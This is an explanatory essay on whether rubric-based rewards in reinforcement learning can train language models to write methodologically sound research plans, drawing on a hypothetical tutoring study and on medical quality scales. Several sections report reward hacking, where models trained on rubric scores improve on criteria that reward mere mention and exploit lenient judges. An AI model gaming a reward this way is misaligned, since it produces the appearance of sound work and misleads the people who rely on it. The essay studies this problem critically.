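# Whether rubrics can reward methodological soundness in proposed experiments and analyses

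## Rubric rewards and sound research plans

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring its answers. A program or a second model gives each answer a number, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is simplest when a computer can check the answer, for example by comparing it with the known solution to a mathematics problem or by running tests on code.

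Researchers have since extended the method to tasks that have no such check, including writing research plans. A research plan states a question, a hypothesis, an experiment or data source, and an analysis, before any result exists. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained models to write plans for research goals in machine learning, medicine and several other sciences. A language model acting as a judge decided which criteria on a list, called a rubric, each plan met. The models' reward, called a rubric reward, was computed from those verdicts.

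Such a reward might lead a model to design better experiments, but it might also lead the model to write plans that mention a control group, a power calculation and a check for confounds (other differences that could explain the result) without fitting any of them to the question.

A plan to test a tutoring program might have one class of 25 pupils use the program for eight weeks while another class of 25, with a different teacher, has ordinary lessons. The hypothesis is that the program helps pupils who are ready to benefit. A t test on the 50 end-of-term scores checks whether the two classes' averages differ by more than chance would explain. The plan is short, readable and cheap to carry out, but it has several faults.

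### Why a judge supplies the reward

There is no single correct plan for testing a tutoring program. Many designs would work, and a good one need not resemble the one a published study used. Goel and colleagues tried the closest substitute for reference answers by training a small model to imitate summaries of the approaches in published papers. The share of rubric criteria its plans met fell from 12.0% to 3.4%. The summaries were vague and met only 24.1% of the criteria, so this is weak evidence against imitation in general, but it does show that published papers don't readily yield reference answers.

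A reward could also come from carrying out the planned experiment and observing the result. Goel and colleagues call this the ideal evaluation but explain that they can't use it. Most science has no simulator for testing plans, and in medicine, trying out a half-trained model's flawed plans would waste resources and raise ethical problems.

Carrying out research plans to score them is slow and expensive, even where nobody could come to harm. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) paid 43 researchers to carry out one idea each in language-model research within three months. Each idea took 103 hours on average, so at $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, a single score required roughly $2,700 in pay. Goel and colleagues sampled eight plans per research goal, in batches of 64, for 100 training steps, which makes at least 6,400 plans (and eight times as many if the batch counts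 goals). Carrying out 6,400 plans at 103 hours each would take about 660,000 hours.

Coding agents have cut this cost for experiments that run entirely on a computer. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns a model's ideas into code, runs them and returns the result as the reward. They applied it to two narrow problems, training a small language model faster and teaching another one mathematics. Running one batch of ideas in parallel needed between 256 and 1,024 graphics processors. Training improved the average idea but not the best one. On the first problem, two simple changes made up 51 of the 128 ideas in the first batch and 119 of 128 near the end.

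Another difficulty is that the system rewarded the performance an idea achieved, which is different from the quality of a test. If a school carried out the tutoring plan, it would get two averages and a p value, which would not show whether the comparison was fair. A badly designed study can produce an impressive result. So even where execution is affordable, a person or a model has to examine the design in order to reward good design.

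### From verdicts to training

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the basic formula. Suppose a rubric has *k* criteria. Criterion *j* has a weight *w<sub>j</sub>*, and the judge's verdict *c<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

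In one version of the method, an essential criterion has a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. With one criterion of each kind, a response that meets the essential and optional criteria but misses the important one scores 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65. A problem with a single checkable answer is a special case where the rubric has one criterion. Other ways of combining verdicts include using negative weights and having a judge give one overall score.

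Goel and colleagues use a language model to extract ten equally weighted criteria from a published paper. The reward is the share of criteria a plan meets, minus a penalty if the plan exceeds 750 words. The judge is a frozen copy of the model from before training. It can supervise the model being trained because only the judge is given the rubric, and checking a plan against a list of criteria is easier than writing a plan that meets unseen ones.

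During training, the model writes a group of plans for the same goal, eight in this case, and the judge scores each one. A plan's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. *SVoT* (2026), which applies the same algorithm to spatial reasoning, gives this formula. The algorithm then adjusts the model to make plans with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

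Only differences in reward within the group affect training, so a criterion has no effect when all eight plans receive the same verdict on it. It changes every reward by the same amount, and subtracting the average removes that change. If all eight versions of the tutoring plan share a fault, a criterion aimed at that fault contributes nothing to training, however heavily the rubric weights it.

### Soundness as a relation between a design and a claim

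A study design is sound when at least one possible result would support the claim being tested and at least one other would count against it.

That makes soundness relative to a claim. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) begin *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*, a chapter of a textbook on experiments, with Clever Hans, a horse who tapped out answers to arithmetic problems with his hoof. The same performances were decent evidence that he produced right answers but poor evidence that he could do arithmetic, because Hans, as the psychologist Oskar Pfungst concluded, was responding to people's subtle cues about when to start and stop tapping.

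Shadish and colleagues argue that validity is a property of inferences and that no method guarantees it. Even a randomized experiment can mislead if more people drop out of one group than the other, if the sample is too small to detect the effect, or if the researchers use the wrong statistics. A plan comes before any inference, so its soundness depends on whether the design, carried out as written, would justify the conclusion.

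In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) offer a more formal version for finished papers in artificial intelligence. They divide a paper into its method, its results, the conclusions from those results, and the overall finding. The paper is sound if the method follows good practice and could plausibly have produced the results, the results jointly support the conclusions, and the conclusions jointly support the finding. They add that a reader can check the steps from results to finding mostly from the paper alone, whereas assessing the method takes background knowledge. A research plan has no results yet, so a judge of plans is assessing almost nothing but the method, which requires that background knowledge.

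Soundness is easy to confuse with other virtues of a plan. The tutoring plan is clear enough for any teacher to follow and feasible enough for a school to run next term, but it still has its faults. A trial with thousands of pupils might be sound but far beyond anyone's budget. Novelty is also separate from soundness, since a replication has almost none and may be an excellent test. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) notes that in early studies readers found model-written ideas highly novel but often less feasible or well grounded than human ones, which suggests that a reader's enthusiasm for an idea is a poor guide to its other qualities. Persuasiveness is probably the hardest to separate from soundness, because good prose can sway a judge, whether human or model. Dycke and Gurevych treat being convincing and being sound as independent properties of a paper.

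Reviewers of research plans assess some of these qualities separately and others together. Registered reports are a journal format in which reviewers assess a study before researchers collect the data. The guidelines of the Society for Research in Child Development (SRCD) list the importance of the question, the logic of the hypotheses, and clarity as separate items, but combine soundness and feasibility in one. PCI Registered Reports' *Guide for Reviewers* also combines these two. The experts whom Goel and colleagues recruited rated soundness, clarity and feasibility separately, and preferred the trained model's plans for soundness but the untrained model's for clarity and feasibility. But the instructions for rating soundness included the phrase "more thorough investigation", and a plan can be thorough without being sound, for example if it takes many extra measurements but compares the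 wrong groups.

### The case for rubric rewards

The case for rubric rewards starts with doctoral advisers, who find problems in students' plans before the work begins, as reviewers of registered reports do for journals. Goel and colleagues appeal to this kind of apprenticeship and argue that a judge's scores can be imperfect as long as they are "directionally correct". Concluding from this that rubric rewards produce sounder research requires five premises.

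1. A rubric can express soundness as a list of criteria. Textbooks give some reason to think so, since Shadish and colleagues themselves catalogue the common threats to validity. But they describe such lists as aids to thought that don't apply equally everywhere, and they quote a warning that a typology cannot replace critical analysis of the particular case. Gunjal and colleagues, for their part, want each criterion to be self-contained, so that a judge can assess it in isolation and without specialist knowledge. That is a sensible requirement for "the plan states its sample size". It is an awkward one for a property that consists in the fit between a design and a claim.

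2. A judge can tell whether a plan meets the criteria. This could fail even with a perfect rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two problems: sometimes the judge credits a response with meeting a criterion that stronger judges say it misses, and sometimes even strong judges applying the rubric prefer responses that are worse overall. A better judge helps with false credit. It can't supply a criterion that the rubric lacks. Goel and colleagues found the models they could run on their own machines too lenient, and had the judge list a plan's weaknesses before giving any verdicts.

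3. The combined score ranks sounder plans higher. Here the judge doesn't have to be right every time. If it is equally lenient toward all eight plans in a group, the leniency cancels when the algorithm subtracts the average. Leniency toward one kind of plan, say the kind that uses the vocabulary of methodology fluently, does not cancel, and training will push toward that kind. Good designs also involve trade-offs. Shadish and colleagues point out that random assignment often strengthens a causal inference while making the result harder to generalize, and that a more varied group of participants does roughly the reverse. A weighted sum has to put a price on each of these, usually before anyone has seen the plan.

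4. The ranking survives training. Researchers can check a judge against experts on the plans that a model writes at the outset, but training then changes the plans, and it changes them in whatever direction the judge happens to reward. Mahmoud and colleagues describe rubric rewards as "proxy objectives" for this reason: the training favours passing the rubric under that particular judge, whatever its authors hoped the rubric would measure. A score that sorts the first thousand plans correctly may sort the last thousand badly.

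5. A design that the judge finds sound on paper proves sound when someone carries it out. Some failures only appear at that stage. A drug trial may assign patients at random, as its plan promised, and still mislead because the sicker patients in one group stopped taking the drug and left. Plans also leave things open. Si and colleagues let their 43 researchers change experimental details such as the datasets and the baselines for comparison, provided that the core method stayed the same, and choices of that sort can decide whether a comparison is fair.

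## Criteria that reward mention and criteria that test soundness

Whether a list of criteria can express soundness, as the first premise claims, depends on how the criteria are written. The same safeguard can be turned into a criterion that almost every plan meets or one that no plan meets. The control group in the tutoring plan is an example.

### Four criteria for one control group

A rubric could check the plan's control group, the class that has ordinary lessons, in at least four ways.

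| Criterion | Does the tutoring plan meet it? | What the writer of a plan has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The plan mentions a control group. | Yes | Include the phrase |
| The plan specifies a control group. | Yes: 25 pupils, ordinary lessons, eight weeks | Say who the pupils are and what they do |
| The control group fits the claim. | No: the two classes have different teachers | Choose a comparison that separates the program from other causes |
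| No rival explanation remains. | No | Rule out every other cause of a difference in scores |

"Mentions a control group" is a presence criterion, meaning that a response meets it just by containing a particular element. A plan can meet it with the sentence "we will include an appropriate control group," even though that sentence commits the researchers to nothing specific.

"Specifies a control group" is also a presence criterion, though it demands more because the writer has to describe the group. Any description would pass, even a class of pupils two years older than those receiving the intervention. Requiring specifics still has some value, because readers can't judge a control group until the plan describes it.

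"The control group fits the claim" is a validity criterion, which a plan meets only when the safeguard suits the claim and the design. The tutoring plan fails because the teacher could explain any difference in scores. Adding "we will adjust for teacher effects" doesn't help, because the pupils who use the program all have one teacher and the rest all have the other, so no analysis of those 50 scores can separate the program's effect from the teacher's. The design has to change, for instance to one that randomly assigns pupils within each class to the program.

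In a sense, a criterion that tests soundness also rewards only wording, because a research plan is text and a model can write "we will assign pupils at random" as easily as "we will adjust for teacher effects". But if a school followed the plan, random assignment would change what the scores meant, while the promised adjustment wouldn't. The judge has to recognize this difference even though both sentences sound like good practice.

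The right control also depends on the claim. Ordinary lessons are a reasonable control for testing whether using the program raises scores, but a poor one for testing whether its feedback does, since pupils who use the program may also get more practice.

The criterion "No rival explanation remains" comes closest to soundness itself, but a judge can never confirm it, only fail to think of a rival. For example, one class may have had better marks to begin with, or the end-of-term test may reuse the program's exercises. A rubric writer can name such rivals in advance and make each one a criterion, but the list will cover only the rivals the writer thought of.

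Almost every plan would pass a criterion that only requires it to mention a control group, and a strict judge would fail every plan on "no rival explanation remains", so neither criterion would distinguish between plans in training.

A presence criterion can sometimes test soundness. "The same teacher takes both classes" only requires the plan to contain that arrangement, yet it addresses a decisive fault. The rubric writer has done the reasoning beforehand, so the judge only has to check whether the arrangement is there. This works as long as plans resemble the one the writer had in mind. A trial that randomly assigned 200 classes, each with its own teacher, would fail the criterion even though it would be a much better test than one teacher taking two classes.

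### How a paper becomes ten criteria

Goel and colleagues rely on reasoning of this kind that researchers did for published papers. Those researchers worked out what their problems required, so a language model that reads a paper can write down requirements that a model planning from scratch would have to discover. The procedure has five steps.

1. A language model, Llama-4-Maverick, reads a paper and describes up to three "insights", meaning new ways of reasoning about the problem or solving it.
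2. For each insight, the model writes a research goal: a self-contained account of the situation that the paper's authors faced, including their constraints and main uncertainties.
3. The model writes 15 criteria, each of which should test a feature that a valid plan must have. Its instructions rule out trivial details and numerical results that nobody could predict.
4. It summarizes the paper's approach as a reference solution, which the judge will later see alongside the criteria.
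5. A second model, Claude-4-Sonnet, cuts the 15 criteria to ten, removing those that break quality guidelines or overlap with others. It also scores the goal, the criteria and the reference solution, and keeps the best of the three sets.

Each paper yields one goal with ten criteria. The training data include 6,872 goals from machine-learning conference papers, 6,573 from preprints in eight quantitative subjects, and a medical set. The method can cover so many papers because no person writes or edits the criteria.

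The one goal that Goel and colleagues print in full is to develop a framework that revises the documentation of software tools so that language models can use the tools better. About half of the ten criteria repeat requirements from the goal, such as full automation and the ability to handle many tools. The rest add requirements. One requires a trial-and-error procedure that imitates how people learn to use tools, and another requires a rule that stops the revisions by comparing consecutive versions. These look like features of the method in the original paper, and even a good plan would not meet them if it solved the problem in a different way.

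A plan could meet all ten criteria, as worded, without proposing any comparison to find out whether the revised documentation is better than the original. The closest criterion is that the method should work with various language models, "demonstrating cross-model generalization capabilities". The criteria describe a good system in some detail but have little to do with whether the experiment is sound. One example can't establish how common this is among thousands of rubrics.

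### What the seven guidelines add

For each specific criterion, the judge also checks the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines. Goel and colleagues derived these guidelines partly from known weaknesses of model-written research ideas.

| Guideline | What the judge looks for in the relevant part of the plan |
|---|---|
| Handles all criteria | It satisfies everything in the criterion, though examples after "such as" are optional |
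| Detailed, specific solution | It explains how to do the work, without vague terms or claims to handle something that it doesn't handle |
| No overlooked flaws or weaknesses | It has no important flaw that would invalidate its satisfaction of the criterion |
| Well-justified rationale | It gives convincing reasons for preferring this approach to simpler ones or to alternative hypotheses |
| Cost and effort efficient | No cheaper or simpler approach would work equally well |
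| No ethical issues | It has no ethical problem or potential for harm |
| Consistent with overall plan | It contradicts no other part of the plan |

The judge finds the part of the plan that addresses the criterion, reasons about it, and lists every guideline it violates. The criterion counts as met only if the list is empty.

The guidelines can turn a criterion that checks whether something is present into one that checks whether it is valid. Suppose a rubric for the tutoring study contains "the plan includes a comparison group". The plan describes one, so a judge who checked only for its presence would give credit. A competent judge who also applied the guidelines would notice the problem with the two teachers and list a violation of "no overlooked flaws", and the plan would get no credit for the criterion. The guidelines also seem to matter in practice. A small model trained without them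 met 19.8% of criteria, compared with 29.7% for one trained with them, although the test applied the same guidelines and so favoured the second model.

However, under the general guideline against flaws, the judge looks only for flaws that undermine a specific criterion, and only in the part of the plan that addresses it. If no criterion concerns the comparison, as in the example about tool documentation, a judge who follows the instructions has no natural place to record that the comparison is unfair.

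Even a judge that is looking for flaws has to find them on its own. "No overlooked flaws" comes with no list of likely flaws for a given design, so it is hard to apply for the same reason as "no rival explanation remains". Goel and colleagues measured how often three leading models agreed when they applied the guidelines to the same plans, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. For each pair of judges, kappa was between 0.57 and 0.63 on "handles all criteria", but between 0.20 and 0.34 on "no overlooked flaws". The judges mostly agreed on whether a plan contained a component but often disagreed about whether something was wrong with it, so on many plans at least one of them must have been mistaken.

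Human experts applied the criteria more leniently than the model judges did. Goel and colleagues asked machine learning experts to check plans against the criteria, and the experts generally gave credit if a plan addressed a criterion, even imperfectly. The model judges agreed 89% to 98% of the time when the experts marked a criterion as unmet, but only 22% to 49% of the time when they marked one as met. The experts were checking whether the plan addressed each criterion, while the models, which had seven guidelines to apply, held it to a stricter standard. The models may have caught flaws that the experts let pass, or they may have raised petty objections, so their strictness doesn't show that they judge soundness better. And since violating any one guideline is enough to fail a criterion, a plan can fail because a step is expensive or badly explained, even if nothing is wrong with the design.

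### What "necessary" leaves open

The experts also rated the criteria. For 100 machine-learning goals, with three experts on each, the average rating was 4.3 out of 5, and the experts considered 84% of the criteria at least necessary for a good plan. No person had edited the criteria, so this is decent evidence that the extraction picks out relevant requirements. However, the experts rated only the machine-learning criteria, and the medical criteria had no such check.

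Experts may approve a criterion as necessary even if it doesn't test soundness. Any good tutoring plan must meet the criterion "The program runs on the school's computers," but meeting it doesn't make the comparison fair. A necessary criterion can also be easy to meet. Full automation was necessary in the example because it was part of the goal, which the model writing the plan could read. Most importantly, ten necessary criteria may not be sufficient together, and rating each criterion on a list doesn't require experts to look for missing ones. A more direct test would take pairs of plans that differ only in a known fault and check whether the criteria distinguish them.

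Missing criteria may be the larger problem. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of responses in which people preferred one response. In many pairs the worse response looked better, since it might be longer, better formatted or more confident. Human annotators wrote criteria for each task from the instructions alone. Model judges that used these criteria picked the preferred response far more accurately than judges that wrote their own, with a gap of 27%. The models were good at checking explicit instructions but poor at working out unstated requirements. For example, a request for a walking tour for elderly people implies rest breaks and accessible routes.

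The fit between a control group and a claim is an unstated requirement of this kind. A research goal seldom specifies that both groups need comparable teachers. Zhang and colleagues used general tasks, such as chat, coding and science questions, so the 27% shouldn't be applied to research plans. Goel's team also gave their model the full paper, which ought to supply many unstated requirements. But a paper mostly records the safeguards that its own design needed. A team that assigned pupils at random had no reason to discuss the danger of comparing two existing classes, so a rubric extracted from its paper may omit that danger.

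Zhang and colleagues' rules for annotators excluded any criterion that depended on features of a particular response, to keep the criteria neutral between the two responses being compared. That is sensible for a fair comparison, but many faults in a research plan arise from choices specific to that plan, and someone who writes criteria without seeing it can anticipate those faults only in general terms.

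### Criteria that repeat the question

If a criterion restates part of the question, a model might meet it by restating that part too. To measure how often this could happen, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGym*, gave a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each research question with its rubric and had it decide which criteria someone could infer from the question alone. Among five existing datasets, the share of such criteria was lowest in HealthBench (11.9%), a set of medical conversations with criteria that doctors wrote, and highest in the Goel datasets for machine learning (31.3%) and preprints (34.1%). In the main PaperGym dataset, the share was 3.7%.

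Wang and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they conclude that a model can raise its reward in the older datasets just by paraphrasing the question. Some repetition of the question is deliberate, since a plan that ignores a stated constraint is a bad plan. The seven guidelines forbid claiming to handle something without doing so, so a strict judge shouldn't give credit for "the framework will be fully automated" unless the plan explains how. The figures also rest on the judgments of one model, the same one that wrote the criteria in PaperGym. A more modest conclusion is that in the datasets closest to this topic, roughly three in ten criteria check whether the plan follows instructions, which seldom mention controls or confounds.

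PaperGym reduces the overlap by using different parts of a paper for the question and the answer. A model divides each paper into its goal, background, method and experimental design. The question comes from the goal and background, and the reference answer comes from the method and experimental design. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then proposes two lists of criteria, one based on the question alone and one based on the question and the reference answer. It merges the lists, removes duplicates and keeps the ten criteria that matter most in light of the reference answer.

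A criterion that overlaps little with the question can still be bad, because it may test an arbitrary detail of one paper. For example, "Pupils take a second test six weeks later" would pass the overlap test for the tutoring study, but a sound plan might not include it. Criteria that depend on the published answer are harder to meet by paraphrasing the question, but they are more likely to penalize a good design for differing from the published one.

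Wang and colleagues raise another objection that bears more directly on soundness. They argue that in earlier datasets, the criteria written for a particular question cover almost nothing except the proposed method, leaving experimental design to the generic guidelines. The rubric about tool documentation fits that description closely. They had DeepSeek-V4-Flash classify about 10,000 criteria from 1,000 questions in their own dataset. It classified 36.2% as concerning experiments, including the setup, measures, baselines and choice of data, and the other 63.8% as concerning the method.

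A typical PaperGym rubric has three or four criteria about experiments, which is an improvement on having none. But the classification is by topic, so "Compares the system with a baseline" counts as a criterion about experiments even if the judge doesn't have to decide whether the baseline is fair. PaperGym also adopts Goel's general guidelines, but as separate criteria with their own share of the reward. A judge can therefore credit a plan for including a control group and record a flaw in the plan under another criterion, whereas in Goel's original scheme the flaw would have cancelled the credit.

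PaperGym-Design, one of the two benchmarks that come with the dataset, tests this part of planning on its own. A model receives the research goal, the background and the method, and must propose the experiments. The test questions come from papers in computer science, economics and physics released after January 2026, so the tested models are less likely to have seen them in training. Claude-Sonnet-5 scored highest, with 39.6 out of 100, followed by DeepSeek-V4-Flash with 37.7, Kimi K2.6 with 36.1 and GPT-5.1 with 34.1. The best model built for scientific tasks scored 23.7.

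These scores need careful interpretation, partly because the model in second place, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, also judged how well every answer covered the criteria. Wang and colleagues found that judges gave very consistent scores across repeated runs, but consistent scores can still be wrong. The meaning of a score of 40 is more uncertain, because the criteria come from the experiments in one published paper. A model loses credit both for leaving out an essential comparison and for choosing a different but equally good one. The benchmark therefore shows that leading models rarely reproduce the features of published designs, but it doesn't measure how many of their designs are unsound.

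### How much weight rests on presence

Mahmoud and colleagues counted presence criteria in rubrics that grade answers to medical questions, not research plans. They took 12,956 criteria for 500 questions from RubricHub, a large collection of automatically generated rubrics, and had a language model sort them by what each one requires the judge to check. They did the same for HealthBench.

| What the judge checks | Share of weight, RubricHub | Share of weight, HealthBench |
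|---|---|---|
| The answer makes a specific statement | 49.4% | 31.6% |
| It lists certain items | 17.9% | 12.6% |
| It has a certain style | 11.3% | 8.6% |
| It includes a safety warning | 8.4% | 18.6% |
| It mentions a topic | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| **All presence criteria** | **90.2%** | **76.1%** |
| It avoids certain content | 5.0% | 14.7% |
| It contains no errors | 3.6% | 7.8% |
| **All criteria about absence or correctness** | **8.6%** | **22.5%** |

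The small remainder fits neither group. Doctors wrote the HealthBench criteria, and three quarters of the weight still goes to criteria that check whether something is present, so the imbalance doesn't arise only when language models write the criteria. The two columns differ partly because HealthBench has criteria that subtract points for bad content.

Mahmoud and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the imbalance. A rubric author can list what a good answer should contain, but nobody can list all the ways an answer might mislead. This is at least as true of research plans, because the usual safeguards make a short list but there is no obvious limit to the ways one can be misapplied in a particular study. The imbalance also matters for training, where Mahmoud and colleagues found that models improved on the presence criteria and not on the rest.

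Nearly half of the weight is on specific statements, so the 90.2% should not be read as the share of criteria that an answer can meet without substance. One criterion requires the answer to state that in pregnancy the volume of blood plasma increases more than the mass of red cells. The rubric's author has already decided that this fact is relevant and true. The criterion is the medical counterpart of "the same teacher takes both classes". Criteria like this suit medical facts better than designs, because the statement about plasma stays true whatever else the answer contains, while the right control group depends on the rest of the plan.

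A judge can also weaken a criterion that its author wrote carefully. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the judge used for training gave credit and three stronger models unanimously refused it. The cases fall into three groups of similar size:

- In 36.0%, the judge accepted part of a compound criterion. If a criterion required random assignment and equal practice time, a tutoring plan might get credit for equal practice time alone.
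- In 34.6%, the judge treated something unstated as though the answer had stated it. A plan that called its two classes "comparable" might get credit for having checked their earlier marks.
- In 29.4%, the judge accepted a related idea or a general match of topic. A plan to adjust for earlier marks might pass as random assignment.

The tutoring examples are hypothetical, but they show how each error moves a validity criterion back towards rewarding mere mention. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both.

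### Quality scales for clinical trials

Medical researchers faced much the same problem with finished trials. A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of several trials, and the researchers conducting it have to decide which trials to trust. Many used a quality scale, which is a rubric with a total score.

Jadad, Moore and colleagues (1996) developed the best-known scale for rating trial reports in *Assessing the Quality of Reports of Randomized Clinical Trials*. It runs from 0 to 5. A report gets one point for describing the trial as randomized, for which a word such as "randomly" is enough, one for describing it as double-blind (neither patients nor researchers knew who received which treatment), and one for describing the patients who withdrew. It gets a fourth point if the method of randomization was appropriate and a fifth if the method of blinding was, and it loses a point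 for each method that was inappropriate.

Three of the five points are therefore given for a description. Adding the word "randomly" to the tutoring plan could gain it a point. But an excellent trial of the program against ordinary lessons could score no more than 3, because pupils know whether they are using a program. In the *Cochrane Handbook for Systematic Reviews of Interventions*, Higgins and Green (2011) explicitly discouraged use of the scale because it emphasizes reporting over conduct and omits allocation concealment, which prevents the people who enrol patients from knowing which group the next patient will join.

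Medicine has since separated the two tasks that the Jadad scale mixed. Reporting checklists cover what information a paper should include. The *CONSORT 2010 Statement* (Schulz, Altman and Moher, 2010), the standard checklist for randomized trials, stresses that it addresses only reporting and makes no recommendations about how to design or conduct a trial. The report of a badly designed trial can follow the checklist perfectly, and readers will then be able to see the fault.

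Risk-of-bias tools address a study's design and conduct. With *RoB 2*, by Sterne, Savović and colleagues (2019), a reviewer answers questions such as whether the order of assignment was random and whether anyone could have foreseen it. The reviewer can answer "no information", and so doesn't have to treat an unreported detail as either a safeguard or a fault. The reviewer also assesses each result separately, because a trial in which patients know their treatment may give a trustworthy count of deaths but a biased measure of pain.

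Testing for soundness lowers agreement between reviewers. Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020) tested the tool and reported the result in their title, *The Revised Cochrane Risk of Bias Tool for Randomized Trials (RoB 2) Showed Low Interrater Reliability and Challenges in Its Application*. Human reviewers with detailed guidance thus disagreed, as the model judges did about overlooked flaws. Some of that disagreement probably arises because soundness is itself hard to judge.

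In *The Hazards of Scoring the Quality of Clinical Trials for Meta-analysis*, Jüni, Witschi and colleagues (1999) showed how much the choice of quality scale can matter. They took 17 trials that compared low-molecular-weight heparin, a newer form of the anti-clotting drug, with standard heparin for preventing blood clots after surgery. They scored the trials with 25 different quality scales and, for each scale, combined the results of the high-quality and low-quality trials separately.

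With six of the scales, the high-quality trials showed little advantage for the newer drug and the low-quality trials showed a clear one, so a reader would conclude that bad research had inflated the benefit. With seven others, only the high-quality trials showed the benefit. With the remaining 12, the results differed little between high- and low-quality trials. The 25 scales were all meant to measure quality, yet a reviewer could have reached opposite conclusions about the drug depending on which one they chose.

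The total scores had no significant association with the trials' results, but one safeguard, blinding the people who assessed the outcome, did. When assessors knew which drug a patient had received, the benefit of the newer drug appeared 35% larger on average. That estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 17 trials, and its confidence interval runs from 1% to 57%. Jüni and colleagues recommended assessing the relevant aspects of method individually instead of relying on a total score. Which aspects are relevant depends on the trial. Knowing which drug a patient received can easily affect how an assessor reads an ambiguous scan for a clot, but it can hardly affect a count of deaths.

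## What it takes to detect each kind of flaw

Jüni and colleagues recommended assessing the relevant parts of a method one at a time, which requires a judge to recognize each flaw in a plan. A judge can find some flaws with little more than arithmetic. Finding others requires knowledge of the subject or the ability to notice what is missing from the plan.

The tutoring plan has five common faults. For each one, a rubric writer could write a criterion that either rewards mentioning the problem or tests whether the design avoids it.

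| Flaw | In the tutoring plan | Criterion that rewards mention | Criterion that tests the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate control | The comparison class gets no extra practice time | The plan includes a control group | The comparison class practises the same material for as long as the program class |
| Confound | Each class has its own teacher | The plan discusses possible confounds | Apart from the program, nothing that affects scores differs systematically between the groups |
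| Sample too small | 25 pupils per group, in two classes | The plan reports a power calculation | Allowing for classes, the study has at least 80% power to detect the smallest effect that matters, and evidence supports its assumptions |
| Misapplied statistics | The t test treats 50 pupils as independent | The plan names a statistical test | If the program did nothing, the planned analysis would report an effect at most 5% of the time |
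| Unfalsifiable hypothesis | "Ready to benefit" has no definition until the scores are in | The plan states a testable hypothesis | The plan names a result that it could obtain and that would count against the hypothesis |

### Controls

A control shows what would have happened without the factor that a claim credits for a result. A design lacks an adequate control when no group gets everything the treated group gets except that factor. Suppose pupils use the tutoring program for 90 minutes a week on top of their lessons. Over eight weeks, they get 12 hours of practice that the comparison class doesn't. If they score higher, the program may have taught them well, or 12 hours of worksheets might have helped as much. A fairer test would give the comparison class 12 hours of worksheets on the same topics.

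*Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists the limitations that reviewers find in papers on artificial intelligence. Two of them are close to missing controls: too few established methods to compare against, and no ablation study. An ablation study removes one component of a system to see how much it contributed, much as worksheets would show how well pupils do with the practice but without the program.

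In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiment designs from published machine-learning papers and edited a flaw into each. One category is the unfair comparison, in which one method gets more tuning, more information or a stronger prompt than its rival. Another is the blocked mechanism, in which the design removes the situation where the method would be useful. An example would be a school testing an error-correction program on pupils who hardly make any errors.

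The missing practice time is hard to see because no sentence in the plan mentions it. The judge has to work out how each class spends its week, and has to know that practice raises scores whoever provides it. Part of this is clerical, since a judge could list each group's hours, materials, teacher and test side by side and find the missing 12 hours by subtraction. But the list would also contain differences that don't matter, such as which room each class uses, and the judge needs to know about teaching to tell which differences matter.

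Detail can also mislead a judge. Ebadian and colleagues read models' explanations for preferring flawed designs and found that one model favoured a design with a small information leak because the design disclosed the leak. The model judged this better than leaving the procedure unspecified. By the same reasoning, the tutoring plan could gain credit for the sentence "the comparison class will receive no additional practice", which describes the fault without fixing it.

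### Confounds

A confound is a factor that differs between the groups, is not part of the treatment, and can affect the outcome by itself. Extra practice comes with the program, so a better comparison activity can cancel it out. But the teachers would still differ if both classes practised for the same number of hours. The line between the two flaws isn't sharp, and Ebadian and colleagues put both under "confounded comparison", their category for designs in which a second factor changes along with the one being tested. That category covers about a fifth of their 1,858 flawed designs. The distinction is still useful to a judge because the two flaws have different remedies.

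A short equation shows why the tutoring plan can't separate the program from the teacher. Let *τ* be the program's effect, and let *u*<sub>1</sub> and *u*<sub>2</sub> be everything else that raises or lowers the scores of a whole class, including its teacher. The difference between the two class averages is then

$$\bar{Y}_1 - \bar{Y}_2 = \tau + (u_1 - u_2) + e$$

where *e* is the chance variation among individual pupils. If the program class scores five points higher, the program may be worth five points and the teachers equal, or the program may be worth nothing and its teacher five points better. Adding pupils to the same two classes shrinks *e* and leaves the rest alone. With a thousand pupils in each class, the school would know the sum of the two effects very precisely and would know no more about the program's share.

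Randomly assigning pupils within each class would solve this, although they might then share the program with their classmates. The school could also assign many classes at random, so that good and bad teachers tend to be spread evenly between the groups.

Software can confirm that a confound is fatal, but only after somebody has identified it. A regression for the tutoring plan would have one column for who used the program and another for who had the first teacher. The two columns would be identical, so the regression could not produce a unique estimate of the program's effect. A programmer could also simulate pupils for whom the program does nothing and the first teacher is better, then run the planned analysis and see that it shows a benefit anyway.

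Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, measured how much models depend on such hints. They simulated 75 datasets with known causes, covering 15 ways a causal analysis can go wrong. In one dataset, a drug looks helpful overall but harms both young and old patients, because age affects who takes the drug and who recovers. Each question came in five versions. The easiest named the confounder and told the model to adjust for it, and the hardest only asked whether the treatment had an effect.

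| Model | Easiest version | Hardest version | Easiest, with code | Hardest, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 60.7% | 17.8% | 56.7% | 32.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.0% | 7.7% | 57.8% | 19.7% |
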